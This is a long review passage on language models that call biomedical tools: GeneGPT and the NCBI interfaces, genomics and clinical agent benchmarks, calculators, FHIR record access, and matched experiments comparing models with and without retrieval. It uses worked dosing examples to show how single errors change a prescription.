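Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GeneGPT*, were the first to teach a language model to use these interfaces. They worked at the US National Library of Medicine, NCBI's parent body, and used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. They didn't train it any further. Instead, they wrote a prompt with four parts:

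- an instruction to answer genomic questions with NCBI's interfaces
- two pieces of documentation, one for the E-utilities and one for BLAST
- four demonstrations, each a question with the right web addresses, NCBI's replies and the answer
- the new question

The demonstrations show each web address followed by an arrow and NCBI's reply. Codex continues the text in the same format, writing an address and then an arrow. The software then stops Codex, requests the last address in the text, and adds NCBI's reply after the arrow. Codex continues from the longer text and can write another address. When it writes a blank line, the software ends the process and extracts the answer.

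Jin and colleagues give the example of a question about the function of the gene associated with rs1241371358. This is the identifier of a single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), a place where people's DNA differs by one letter. GeneGPT answered in two steps:

1. It requested `esummary.fcgi?db=snp&retmax=10&retmode=json&id=1241371358`. The summary gave the gene as LRRC23.
2. It requested `esummary.fcgi?db=gene&retmax=10&retmode=json&id=10233` and answered "Predicted to be active in cytosol."

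GeneGPT found the number 10233 in the first reply, so it skipped the esearch step that the documentation recommends. None of the demonstrations contained this shortcut. The final answer counted as correct because it matched NCBI's record, but a doctor would learn little from it. It gives only the place in the cell where the gene's product is probably active, without explaining what the product does there.

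### Results on GeneTuring and GeneHop

The GeneTuring benchmark originally had 12 genomics tasks with 50 questions each. Jin and colleagues tested GeneGPT on the nine tasks that NCBI's databases could help with. GeneGPT averaged 0.83 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for the new Bing, Microsoft's chatbot with web search, and 0.12 for ChatGPT. GeneGPT placed all or nearly all SNPs on the right chromosome, whereas Bing scored 0.01 on that task. The web has many pages about genes but few about individual SNPs.

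Bing scored higher than GeneGPT's full prompt on one task, naming the genes associated with a disease (0.84 against 0.76). Jin and colleagues suggest this is because many web pages cover gene functions, and a search engine can find them. According to the error analysis in *GeneGPT*, 15 of the system's 20 errors on this task came from using the wrong interface or none, for example searching the Gene database instead of OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases.

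Demonstrations mattered more than documentation. GeneGPT failed every task when the prompt contained only one piece of documentation. With only the LMP10 example, it did about as well as with the full prompt on everything except DNA sequences, which it could handle with a BLAST example. With both demonstrations, it scored 0.83, slightly more than the 0.80 it scored with the full prompt. However, neither demonstration shows how to look up a disease, and without such an example the disease score fell from 0.76 to 0.66.

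Two demonstrations are not enough for some models. In *Beyond GeneGPT*, Chen, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2025) repeated the test with Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 0.838 with the full prompt and 0.813 with two demonstrations, but the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 0.838 to 0.467.

Jin and colleagues also wrote GeneHop, a set of 150 questions that need several steps, like the one about rs1241371358. GeneGPT scored 0.50 and Bing 0.24. GeneGPT made 29 errors on the questions about the function of a SNP's gene. In all of them, it called the right database but took the wrong information from the reply.

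Scores on these tests depend heavily on how answers are marked. One GeneTuring task is to locate a DNA sequence in the human genome. In 2023 GeneGPT scored 0.44 on it, mostly from half marks for giving the right chromosome but the wrong position. A later version of the benchmark required only the chromosome, and GeneGPT, using a different base model, scored 91%.

### Larger tests with newer models

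Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) describe that later version in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*. They expanded the benchmark to 16 tasks with 100 questions each, put all 1,600 questions to ten systems, and graded 48,000 answers by hand. A completely wrong answer scored −1 and an admission that the system couldn't answer scored 0, so guessing could lower a system's overall score. SeqSnap, which they built by connecting OpenAI's GPT-4o to the E-utilities and BLAST, had the best overall score.

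Because they also tested GPT-4o alone and with web search, their results show which kind of access helps with which question:

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with web search | SeqSnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a gene's Ensembl identifier to its official symbol | Wrong 99% of the time | 99% correct | Mostly wrong |
| Find the chromosome of a SNP | Almost always wrong | Little change | 100% correct |
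| Find the chromosome that a DNA sequence comes from | Near zero | Near zero | 92% correct |

Ensembl is a European genome database with its own numbering of genes. SeqSnap's failure to convert Ensembl identifiers is surprising because GeneGPT converted them perfectly through the same NCBI interfaces. Shang and colleagues say SeqSnap sorts questions by type, and they list database calls for SNPs, sequences and genome positions, but none for gene names. SeqSnap probably answered the naming questions from memory, even though it was connected to the right database.

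GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer ones also do badly on these questions without tools. Abdelsalam and colleagues gave the 1,600 questions to six models, with and without tools. Their system, GeneGenie, plans the database calls, searches three curated collections of gene and protein data, runs the calls and writes an answer. Without tools, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 253 questions right. With them, all six models got between 952 and 1,158 right, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest, so access to the databases mattered much more than the choice of model.

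Some of this gap comes from formatting. Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only exact matches, and GeneGenie specified the answer format, while the models without tools received only the question. But most of the improvement is probably real, because two language models that graded the answers for accuracy and completeness also rated the answers produced with tools more than 4 points higher on a 10-point scale.

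GeneGenie did very badly at deciding whether a gene codes for a protein, a simple yes-or-no task. The median model got 8% right, while random guessing would get about half right. Abdelsalam and colleagues blame ambiguous entries in NCBI's Gene database and inadequate prompts. A score so far below chance suggests that the format of the answers also played a part.

Access to more sources also improved accuracy at identifying the genes associated with a disease, the task on which Bing scored highest in 2023. *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks* tested BTE-RAG, which retrieves facts from many biomedical databases at once. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on this task from 56% to 80%. GeneGPT's method, with the same base model, scored between the two. No single database contains all the relevant knowledge about diseases.

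### Why database calls fail

OpenAI has since withdrawn Codex, so nobody can rerun the original GeneGPT. In *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Abedini, Shami and Silvello (2026) rebuilt it with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and sorted its mistakes into missing data, malformed calls and loss of focus in long results.

**Missing data** means the correct answer isn't in NCBI's databases, or at least not in the reply. Chen and colleagues put 17 of the 50 gene-location questions in this category, even though the system could fall back on web search. Sometimes the record exists but ranks too low to be returned. Qwen2.5 once left out `sort=relevance` when it looked up the gene RGS16 and requested only a few results, so it may never have received the right record.

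**Malformed calls** are requests in the wrong format. GPT-4o-mini often didn't write addresses and arrows in the format GeneGPT's software required, so the software found nothing to run and the system looped without answering. In one version, accuracy on human DNA sequences was 0.07, compared with 0.42 in the original study. Small models have particular trouble with this. *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025) also found that they built incorrect addresses or failed to extract the answer from the reply.

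**Loss of focus** happens when a long database reply distracts the model from the question. A database record contains far more than the model needs. Chen and colleagues measured one gene summary at 5,659 tokens in the compact JSON format and 6,820 in XML. Codex could take in only about 8,000 tokens at once, including the prompt. Newer models can take in much more, but Abedini and colleagues still found loss of focus with GPT-4o-mini. Cutting off long replies is a poor solution because it can remove the answer.

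A different kind of error is harder to notice because the call works but returns the wrong record. For example, TFA is the official symbol of one gene and an old alias of another. When Chen and colleagues asked for the official symbol of the gene known as TFA, NCBI ranked the gene officially named TFA first, and the model chose it.

Genome positions can also cause confusion because the human genome has several reference versions, called assemblies, and the same piece of DNA can have different coordinates in each. GeneTuring uses the assembly hg38, but BLAST often returned positions from an older one, GRCh37, so the model had the right chromosome but a position that was wrong for hg38. A doctor faces the same ambiguity when a laboratory report gives a variant's position without naming the assembly.

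### OpenBioLLM and GenomAgent

Both replications led to new systems that divide the work among several agents. In OpenBioLLM, by Chen and colleagues, one agent decides which tool to use, others write the calls, another checks whether the results are sufficient, and a final one writes the answer. The agents now supply only the arguments, and ordinary code builds the web address and always adds settings such as `sort=relevance`. This prevents many malformed calls, though an agent can still choose the wrong search term or database.

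The best version of OpenBioLLM scored 0.849 on the nine GeneTuring tasks, hardly more than the 0.838 of a single Qwen2.5 model with an improved prompt. Dividing the work helped more with questions that need several steps. On GeneHop, a version with a larger controlling model scored 0.830, compared with about 0.73 for the best single model. OpenBioLLM also answered 40% to 50% faster, but it checks on BLAST searches every 10 seconds, which is more often than NCBI's guidelines allow.

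GenomAgent, by Abedini and colleagues, addresses missing data by querying the database of official gene names and the UC Santa Cruz genome browser as well as NCBI. For long web pages, one agent writes a short program to extract the relevant part, so the full page doesn't fill the prompt. GenomAgent scored 0.93 on the nine tasks and cost $2.11 to run, while GeneGPT scored 0.83 and cost $10.06.

Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which part of the design produced the improvement, because they didn't test the system with one part removed at a time (an ablation). The extra databases may account for most of the improvement. They also changed how they marked DNA sequence questions, where the score rose most, from 0.66 to 0.85. They write that they applied the new marking to both systems, but the GeneGPT scores in their comparison are identical to those published in 2023. Some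 of the gain on these questions may therefore come from the marking.

### Standard connectors

GeneGPT's developers had to explain NCBI's interfaces to the model in a prompt. Many current systems instead use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP connector lists its tools, with a description and the arguments of each. The chat application passes this list to the model, the model chooses a tool and fills in the arguments, and the connector makes the request. Any compatible application can use the same connector. In the paper by Abedini and colleagues, "MCP" stands for "Multi-source Coordination Protocol", a different protocol that sends queries to several databases at once.

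Anthropic's *PubMed* connector for Claude has seven tools, which search for articles, fetch their details and abstracts, find related articles, look up an article from its citation, convert identifiers, fetch full text and check copyright. Scripps AI Enablement's *Anthropic PubMed Connector* describes it as read-only and built on the E-utilities, so its requests are much like those above. The connector can fetch full text only for papers in PubMed Central, so the model has to rely on the abstract for other papers.

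All seven tools deal with papers, so with this connector alone Claude can find articles about a gene but can't open its record in the Gene database. *MCPmed* (2025) introduces connectors for GEO, NCBI's archive of gene activity data, and two other biology databases. It argues that web services should describe their functions and data in a form that models can use directly.

In April 2026, OpenAI released a plugin for the life sciences alongside GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology research. The plugin includes more than 50 databases and tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*, and R&D World reports that PubMed and NCBI's other databases are among them. Access to GPT-Rosalind is restricted, but anyone can use the plugin with OpenAI's ordinary models.

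These products are mainly for research. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* names researchers, clinical coordinators and regulatory staff as its users. But a doctor can use the same connectors, and a question about treatment leads to the same kind of PubMed search.

### From gene lookup to clinical decisions

GeneTuring shows that a model with the right database call can answer questions that it nearly always gets wrong from memory. This can help a doctor who has only an old gene name find the current one and newer papers about the gene. A tool call also returns a record number that someone can check.

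But these questions are much simpler than clinical ones. Each names the gene, SNP or sequence to look up, and most have one correct answer in a database. None of the 16 tasks describes a patient or asks whether a variant causes disease. Even the task on genes "associated" with a SNP mostly tests location, since NCBI links a SNP to the gene it lies in, whether or not the SNP has any effect.

Doctors who receive a genetic test result usually need to know whether the variant is harmful. Laboratories and expert panels submit their classifications of variants, from benign to pathogenic, to ClinVar, a separate NCBI database. A model can search it through the E-utilities by setting `db=clinvar`. The results are harder to interpret than a gene symbol because laboratories sometimes disagree about a variant, classify many as being of uncertain significance, and revise classifications as evidence accumulates.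 A useful test would check whether the model reports this disagreement and uncertainty, and whether it matches the variant to the patient's disease.

Suppose a patient is about to start fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, and a genetic test finds the variant rs3918290. A database call will correctly return the gene DPYD on chromosome 1, which would earn full marks on GeneTuring. DPYD codes for the enzyme that breaks down fluorouracil, and this variant disables the enzyme, so a normal dose could kill the patient. A model could identify the gene and still recommend that dose. To choose a treatment, the doctor also needs to know whether the patient has one copy of the variant or two, what the current guideline recommends in each case, and which other drugs would work against this cancer.

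## Calculators, drug databases and patient records as tools

A treatment decision usually takes several lookups. Suppose the man with atrial fibrillation lives in France, and his doctor asks an agent for the right dose of apixaban. The agent can read his record, calculate his creatinine clearance, look up the European label, and search a guideline to check that he needs an anticoagulant at all. Later steps use the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake can end up in the prescription.

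### Four tools for one patient

Most commercial record systems support FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that divides a patient's record into pieces called resources. A laboratory result is an Observation, a diagnosis is a Condition, and a drug order is a MedicationRequest. Software reads them with GET requests, which look much like requests to NCBI. This one asks for a patient's latest creatinine:

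`GET Observation?patient=1234&code=2160-0&_sort=-date&_count=1`

The code 2160-0 means blood creatinine in LOINC, an international list of laboratory tests. A query to the patient record with this code returns the value with its unit, date and status.

The calculator is a short program that the model calls like any other tool. A detailed description helps the model call it correctly. In ToolUniverse, a collection of tools for biomedical agents, Zitnik Lab's *Ncbi Gene Tools* includes example inputs and an instruction to run the search tool before the gene summary tool. A clearance calculator's description would need to state the units, because the program can't detect whether a weight is in pounds or kilograms.

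The FDA provides US drug labels through a public interface called openFDA. The request `drug/label.json?search=openfda.generic_name:apixaban&limit=1` returns a label divided into sections such as dosage and interactions. European labels are mostly PDF files, so software has to split and search them as it does with guidelines. Advice on interactions also varies by country. If the man takes itraconazole, the US label recommends halving his 5 mg dose of apixaban, while the European label advises against taking the two drugs together.

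The guideline search determines whether the patient needs an anticoagulant. European cardiologists use a stroke-risk score that gives him one point for being between 65 and 74. They advise considering an anticoagulant at a score of one and recommend it at a score of two. High blood pressure would add a point, so a single diagnosis in his record can change the advice.

*FHIR-RAG-MEDS* (Kabak, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues, 2026) combines record reading with guideline search. The software fetches the patient's recent diagnoses, drugs and test results, and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, summarizes them. It then finds the four guideline passages closest to the summary and the doctor's question, and the same model writes the answer. An automated grader gave the system 4.0 out of 5 on dementia questions, compared with 3.2 for Llama 3.1 8B alone, and 4.4 compared with 4.1 on chronic obstructive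 pulmonary disease. But physicians based the questions on guidelines in the corpus and wrote them about fictional patients, so real records may be harder. The summary is also a weak point, because if it omits a test result such as creatinine, the model writes the answer without that result.

### How one error changes the dose

With the right inputs, the man's clearance is 22 mL/min, and the European label sets his dose at 2.5 mg twice daily. Each row below changes one thing:

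| Error | Clearance (mL/min) | Resulting dose, twice daily |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 2.5 mg |
| Wrong tool: the agent looks up the US label | 22 | 5 mg |
| Wrong input: it uses last year's creatinine, 1.9 mg/dL | 34 | 5 mg |
| Wrong unit: it enters his weight in pounds (154) | 49 | 5 mg |
| Wrong unit: it enters his creatinine in µmol/L (256) | 0.25 | No apixaban |
| Misread output: it applies the dose for treating a clot | 22 | 10 mg for a week, then 5 mg |

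Four of the five errors at least double the dose. Only the creatinine unit error gives an impossible number, which a simple range check would reject. A clearance of 49 is quite ordinary at age 74, so a doctor would have little reason to question it. FHIR can store the unit alongside the value, so ordinary code can convert the value before the calculation, which is safer than relying on the model to detect a wrong unit.

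Some errors matter for one patient but not another. CKD-EPI, the equation many laboratories use to report kidney function, also gives 22 for this man, but it ignores weight. If he weighed 100 kg, the Cockcroft–Gault equation would give 32 and the dose would be 5 mg. CKD-EPI would still give 22, and he would get only 2.5 mg. A developer who tested the agent only on the lighter man would not discover that using CKD-EPI was a mistake.

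### What calculators add

Each question in *MedCalc-Bench*, a 2024 benchmark, describes a patient and requires the model to compute the result of one of 55 medical calculators. None of the models in the original study was reliable enough for clinical use. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) argues that the benchmark mostly tests whether models have memorized formulas that doctors don't memorize.

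To check this, he put the calculator's formula and scoring rules in the prompt. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on 1,100 questions. GLM-4.7 rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275. Each comparison used the same model, so the formula explains the gain. The 51.9% baseline may be too high, because GLM-4.6V could run Python code and perhaps did so without being asked.

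OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking, a much stronger model, solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V got wrong in its best run. If it also solved every question GLM-4.6V got right, it would score about 95%. That would add about 13 points to the 30 gained from the formula, though GPT-5.2-Thinking also had web search and other tools.

Calculators can be wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's programs. One used a conversion factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4 for fentanyl patches, which understates their morphine equivalent about 18-fold. Another misspelt "liver disease" in its code, so it never gave points for that condition. A model that called these programs perfectly would still repeat their errors. Hospitals therefore need to test each calculator against its published source before connecting it to a model.

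Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentMD*, had language models build the calculators as well as use them. GPT-3.5 screened about 340,000 PubMed abstracts, and GPT-4 turned the relevant ones into 2,164 small programs. For each patient, the MedCPT retriever finds the ten closest calculators, and the model picks one and runs it. The test had 350 multiple-choice questions that didn't name the calculator:

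| Base model | Without calculators | With calculators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4 | 40.9% | 87.7% |

Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 added 9 points without the calculators and 33 points with them. GPT-3.5 with the calculators also scored higher than GPT-4 without them. A clinic would probably see smaller gains, because GPT-4 wrote the questions from calculators in the collection, so every question had a suitable calculator.

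GPT-4 chose the wrong calculator for 62 questions but still answered 26 of them correctly. Different risk scores often lead to the same conclusion, and a model can guess the right option on a multiple-choice question. Scoring only the final answer therefore misses some wrong tool choices.

When the researchers told the model which calculator to use, it did better by running the calculator than by reading the abstract that described it. Goodell and colleagues also found that calculators worked better than retrieval, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*. In their tests, agents built on Llama gave wrong answers 88% of the time without purpose-built calculators and 16% with them. For agents built on GPT, the error rate fell from 64% to 4.8%.

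Results are much worse when the model also has to find the inputs. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with access to a hospital database, web search and Python. The 118 tasks are vague requests, such as asking how risky a patient's chest pain is, and most need several calculators. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, chose 67% of the right calculators and found 71% of the inputs, but only 34% of its results were correct. GPT-5 got 27% right and used Python only about once every 17 tasks.

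Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to plan its work and use the tools. The share of inputs it found rose from 9% to 71%, the same as for Claude Opus 4.5. Its share of correct results rose from 3% to 15%, still less than half the larger model's share. Training can teach a small model to fetch data, but a stronger model still seems better at choosing calculators and applying their rules.

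### Reading the record correctly

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) simulates a record system using de-identified data from 100 Stanford patients, with about 785,000 entries. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks for it, half of which only require reading the record. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 85% of the reading tasks and 54% of those that required changing the record. Some answers failed only because of their format, such as a sentence instead of a number.

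Later tests focus on harder questions. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) has 2,931 questions from clinicians, including some for which the patient record has no relevant entry. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026), the best system answered 77% of questions correctly, and its developers want a person to verify its answers.

An agent can also find the right entry and misunderstand it. A MedicationRequest shows that someone ordered a drug, but the patient may never have received it. A diagnosis with the status "entered-in-error" was recorded by mistake and shouldn't be counted. If the man's record lists high blood pressure with that status, an agent that ignores the status will give him two points for stroke risk instead of one.

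*PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can check claims against the records of 225 synthetic patients. A typical claim is that the patient received a vaccine during the latest completed visit. The model has to label the claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence, and cite the right entries. FHIR labels a completed visit "finished", so a search for the status "completed" fails.

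Adding a sentence about this to the prompt raised the share of fully correct responses by GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, from 40.7% to 51.3%. But when the record held no evidence about the claim, the share of correct labels fell from 49% to 29%. Without the added sentence, the model had often failed to find the visit and answered "insufficient evidence", which happened to be correct in these cases. It found the visit every time when the sentence was included, but often misread what it found.

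The hint's effect varied a lot between models. The hint raised GPT-5.6 Terra from 36% to 80%, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained less than 2 points.

A fuller explanation worked much better in a separate test on edited records of 74 real patients. When Cuturrufo and colleagues told both GPT-5.6 models how to interpret every relevant status, the models' success rates rose from about 63% to 97% and 99%. This fix is easy, but an incomplete explanation can do harm. A note that described only which laboratory results count as usable made both models more likely to report support that the record didn't contain.

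Good logs help people find such errors. The agents in *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) mainly use tools that open one patient's record at a time, and the software logs every call. A reviewer can replay the calls to check what the agent retrieved and whether it supports the report.

### Writing orders into the record

Letting an agent write to patient records carries different risks from letting it read them. If an agent misreads a creatinine result, the doctor can still question the dose it suggests. If the agent writes the order itself, a pharmacist may dispense the drug before anyone notices the error, and other software will treat the order as genuine. Repeating a read request is usually harmless, but an agent that gets no reply to a write request and tries again can create a second order for the same drug.

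One type of task in *MedAgentBench* shows how quickly an error can become a dose. The agent checks a patient's potassium and, if it is below 3.5 mmol/L, orders 10 mEq of replacement for every 0.1 below that level. At 3.2, the order is

(3.5 − 3.2) ÷ 0.1 × 10 = 30 mEq.

An agent that used an older result of 2.9 would order 60 mEq. The rule also doesn't account for the kidneys, which remove excess potassium. An agent that follows the rule exactly would pass the test, but for the man with a clearance of 22, even the correct 30 mEq might raise his potassium too far and disturb his heart rhythm.

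*MedAgentBench* only checks what the agent would have written to the record. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) lets agents create the orders in a test system and then checks the record. Its 100 tasks are adapted from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. A task takes 27 tool calls on average and counts as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts.

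These scores are low, but an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. With 6.7 checkpoints per task on average, an agent that passed each one 89% of the time would complete only about 46% of tasks, if the checkpoints were independent. Finding data accounted for just 10% of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints and clinical reasoning for 43%. The model rarely reached a wrong conclusion and more often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

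When placing orders, the agent most often failed by describing the right order in the note without creating it. This could be more dangerous than an obvious failure, because a doctor who reads that the agent has ordered a scan will assume it is on the way. Software can catch the error by comparing the note with the orders in the record.

Hospitals can limit the other risks by giving an agent read-only access or by letting it save only drafts. Jiang and colleagues describe an agent that prepares antibiotic orders for a physician to review and sign. The physician still has to check each draft carefully, since a tired doctor may sign a plausible but wrong dose.

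### How much the agent adds to its model

A system's score depends on its base model, its tools and the software that connects them. *PhysicianBench* gave every model the same tools and software, so the differences in score come from the models. GPT-5.4 completed 28% of tasks, and its successor GPT-5.5 completed 46%. GPT-5.5 looked up more of the record on the tasks where it beat Claude Opus 4.6. Opus sometimes contradicted the record, and in one case it wrote that a patient was not taking an acid-reducing drug that the record listed.

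*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) compared Meta's Llama-4 with OpenManus, an open-source agent built on it, in simulated conversations with patients. Llama-4 alone made the right diagnosis in 51.4% of cases. OpenManus scored 48.1% as supplied and 60.3% after the researchers adapted its prompt and encouraged it to use tools. Even the higher score was not a statistically significant improvement, and it required processing almost 12 times as much text. On a set of difficult medical questions, OpenManus did significantly better than Llama-4, which got 23% right, but still answered only 30% correctly.

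These gains are much smaller than those from medical calculators, probably because the tools didn't suit the task. OpenManus had general tools, such as a web browser and a code runner, which can't reveal a symptom that the agent didn't ask about. A medical calculator, by contrast, performs the calculation required for a dosing question.

The software that connects a model to its tools, called a harness, controls which tools the model is shown, runs its tool calls and determines when it stops. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. No harness was best for every model. On average, the choice of model explained 58% of the variation in scores, the harness 12%, the fit between model and harness 12%, and chance differences between runs 18%.

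How a harness presents its tools can also make a model waste effort. When Wang and colleagues made models search for each tool before using it, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 kept calling tools by name without searching first, and the software rejected the calls. On calculation tasks, it used three times as much text and scored no higher.

On calculation and record-search tasks, the harnesses differed mainly in how often the agent gave an answer. With the same model, the share of tasks answered varied by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. One agent can therefore score higher than another because it finishes more often, even if its answers are no more accurate.

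## Experiments with the same model with and without retrieval

In a matched experiment, researchers ask a model the same questions with and without retrieved passages in the prompt, and keep everything else the same. This separates the effect of retrieval from the effects of the model and the software around it. In early experiments, retrieval appeared to clearly improve performance. Later experiments found that it helped weaker models but made some of the strongest perform worse.

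### What a matched experiment measures

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with and without retrieval. Retrieval fixes some answers that were wrong and breaks others that were right, so its effect on accuracy is

effect = (answers fixed − answers broken) ÷ questions.

If retrieval fixes 60 answers and breaks 50 on a 1,000-question test, accuracy rises by 1 percentage point, although 110 answers changed. A small average effect can therefore hide a lot of benefit and harm. It can also be due to chance, since 110 coin tosses often split about as unevenly as 60 to 50.

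The prompts with and without retrieval have to be identical except for the retrieved passages. If only the RAG prompt tells the model to reason step by step, some of the gain may come from that instruction. Even a careful experiment tests only one combination of corpus, retriever and base model. If retrieval lowers accuracy, the retriever may have found the wrong passages or the model may have misused the right ones, and the final accuracy doesn't show which.

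### The early optimism

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIRAGE, a benchmark of 7,663 questions from five existing datasets, and MedRAG, a toolkit for testing RAG systems on it. Six models first answered the questions without retrieval, reasoning step by step. They then answered again with 32 passages retrieved from a corpus of PubMed abstracts, textbooks, Wikipedia and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.

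All six models scored higher on average with retrieval. GPT-3.5 gained the most, rising from 60.7% to 71.6%, which nearly matched GPT-4's 73.4% without retrieval. Xiong and colleagues suggested that retrieval could be a more efficient way to improve medical answers than larger-scale training.

GPT-4 rose from 73.4% to 80.0%, but its results on the five datasets went in different directions:

| Dataset | Type of question | Questions | GPT-4 from memory | GPT-4 with retrieval |
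|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | Exam | 1,089 | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| MedQA-US | Exam | 1,273 | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| MedMCQA | Exam | 4,183 | 69.9% | 66.7% |
| PubMedQA* | Research paper | 500 | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| BioASQ-Y/N | Research paper | 618 | 84.3% | 92.6% |

With retrieval, GPT-4 did worse on all three sets of exam questions. Its entire gain came from the two sets of research questions, whose source papers were in the corpus. The original PubMedQA questions came with the text needed to answer them. Xiong and colleagues removed that text, so the retriever had to find it, and it ranked the right passage first for 79.6% of the questions. Without retrieval, GPT-4 did little better on PubMedQA than guessing among the three options.

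The average also gives each dataset equal weight, although the exam sets contain 85% of the questions. If every question counts equally, GPT-4's score rises only from 74.2% to 74.6%.

The gain on research questions is still useful, because doctors ask what particular trials found. But it depends on searching the right corpus. When GPT-3.5 could search only StatPearls, its accuracy on BioASQ fell from 74% without search to between 58% and 61%, depending on the retriever.

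A later meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright (2025) in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* (JAMIA) also favoured retrieval. It pooled 20 studies, according to the review by Yang, Wong and colleagues. It estimated an odds ratio of 1.35 for RAG systems against baseline models (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). If a baseline model gets 70% of questions right, its odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, or 70 ÷ 30 = 2.33. Multiplying by 1.35 gives odds of 3.15, or 76% right.

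The studies pooled in this estimate weren't all matched experiments. One tested Almanac, a RAG system built on medical guidelines. *Integrating Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models in Nephrology* describes a comparison of Almanac with ChatGPT, Bing and Bard on 314 clinical questions. These are different products, and Bing had its own web search, so the comparison can't separate the effect of retrieval from their other differences. A single pooled figure also hides the kind of difference seen in MIRAGE between exam questions and research questions.

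### Following 200 questions from search to answer

Kim and colleagues checked the intermediate steps as well as the final answers to find out where retrieval goes wrong. They used 100 questions that patients had asked on an online consultation platform and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the small model Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers.

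They tested what they call conventional RAG, which searches with the original question and gives the model the top passages unfiltered. They surveyed 35 published studies to choose settings that would resemble common practice. MedCPT searched a corpus of PubMed, textbooks, StatPearls, Wikipedia and guidelines from nine organizations, and the model received the top 16 passages.

Each question had a list of must-have statements, which are single facts that an adequate answer has to include. There were 1,924 of them for the 200 questions. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,482 judgements:

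| What the experts judged | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Whether each retrieved passage supported each must-have statement | 30,784 |
| Whether each reference in an answer came from each retrieved passage | 26,032 |
| Whether each factual statement in an answer was true | 15,970 |
| Whether each answer included each must-have statement | 7,696 |

Nine medical students made the first two kinds of judgement, and nine residents and clinical fellows made the others. The residents and fellows didn't know which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval. Each judged all four answers to a question, so differences in how strictly they graded had less effect on the comparison.

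The search performed badly. On average, only 21.8% of the top 16 passages for each question, or about 3.5 passages, supported any must-have statement. For 31% of questions, none did. Coverage, the share of must-have statements that at least one retrieved passage supported, was 40.7% overall, 27.8% for exam questions and 53.6% for patient questions. Exam questions make poor search queries because they typically describe symptoms and test results without naming the disease.

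The average question had about 9.6 must-have statements. The retrieved passages supported roughly 3.9 of them, and the passages that GPT-4o cited supported 2.9. For the other 6.7, the model relied on its memory, gave no supporting passage or left the statement out.

GPT-4o's answers became less accurate with retrieval. The share of answers with no false statements fell from 68% (136 answers) to 62% (124), and the share that included every must-have statement fell by 2.5 percentage points. The losses were smaller when measured by individual statements, at 1.6 points for factuality (whether the statements are true) and 0.3 for completeness (whether the must-have statements are included).

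Completeness fell more for Llama-3.1-8B. With retrieval, the share of must-have statements it included dropped by 5.3 percentage points, while its share of fully factual answers barely changed (39.5% to 38.5%).

The 12-answer difference for GPT-4o could be partly due to chance. Experts also agreed only moderately on which statements were false, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The evidence that conventional retrieval failed to help is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the harm.

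### Why facts disappeared from the answers

To find out why the models left facts out, Kim and colleagues sorted the must-have statements by what had happened to the evidence for them. They then compared how fully the answers covered the same statements with and without retrieval:

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o, without → with | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
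| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

The first two rows are hard to interpret. A model that writes about a fact is more likely to cite a passage for it, so sorting by citation partly guarantees that the first row will look better than the second. The last row avoids this problem because it depends only on the search. When the search missed the evidence for a fact, both models mentioned that fact less often than they had from memory, and the drop was large for Llama-3.1-8B.

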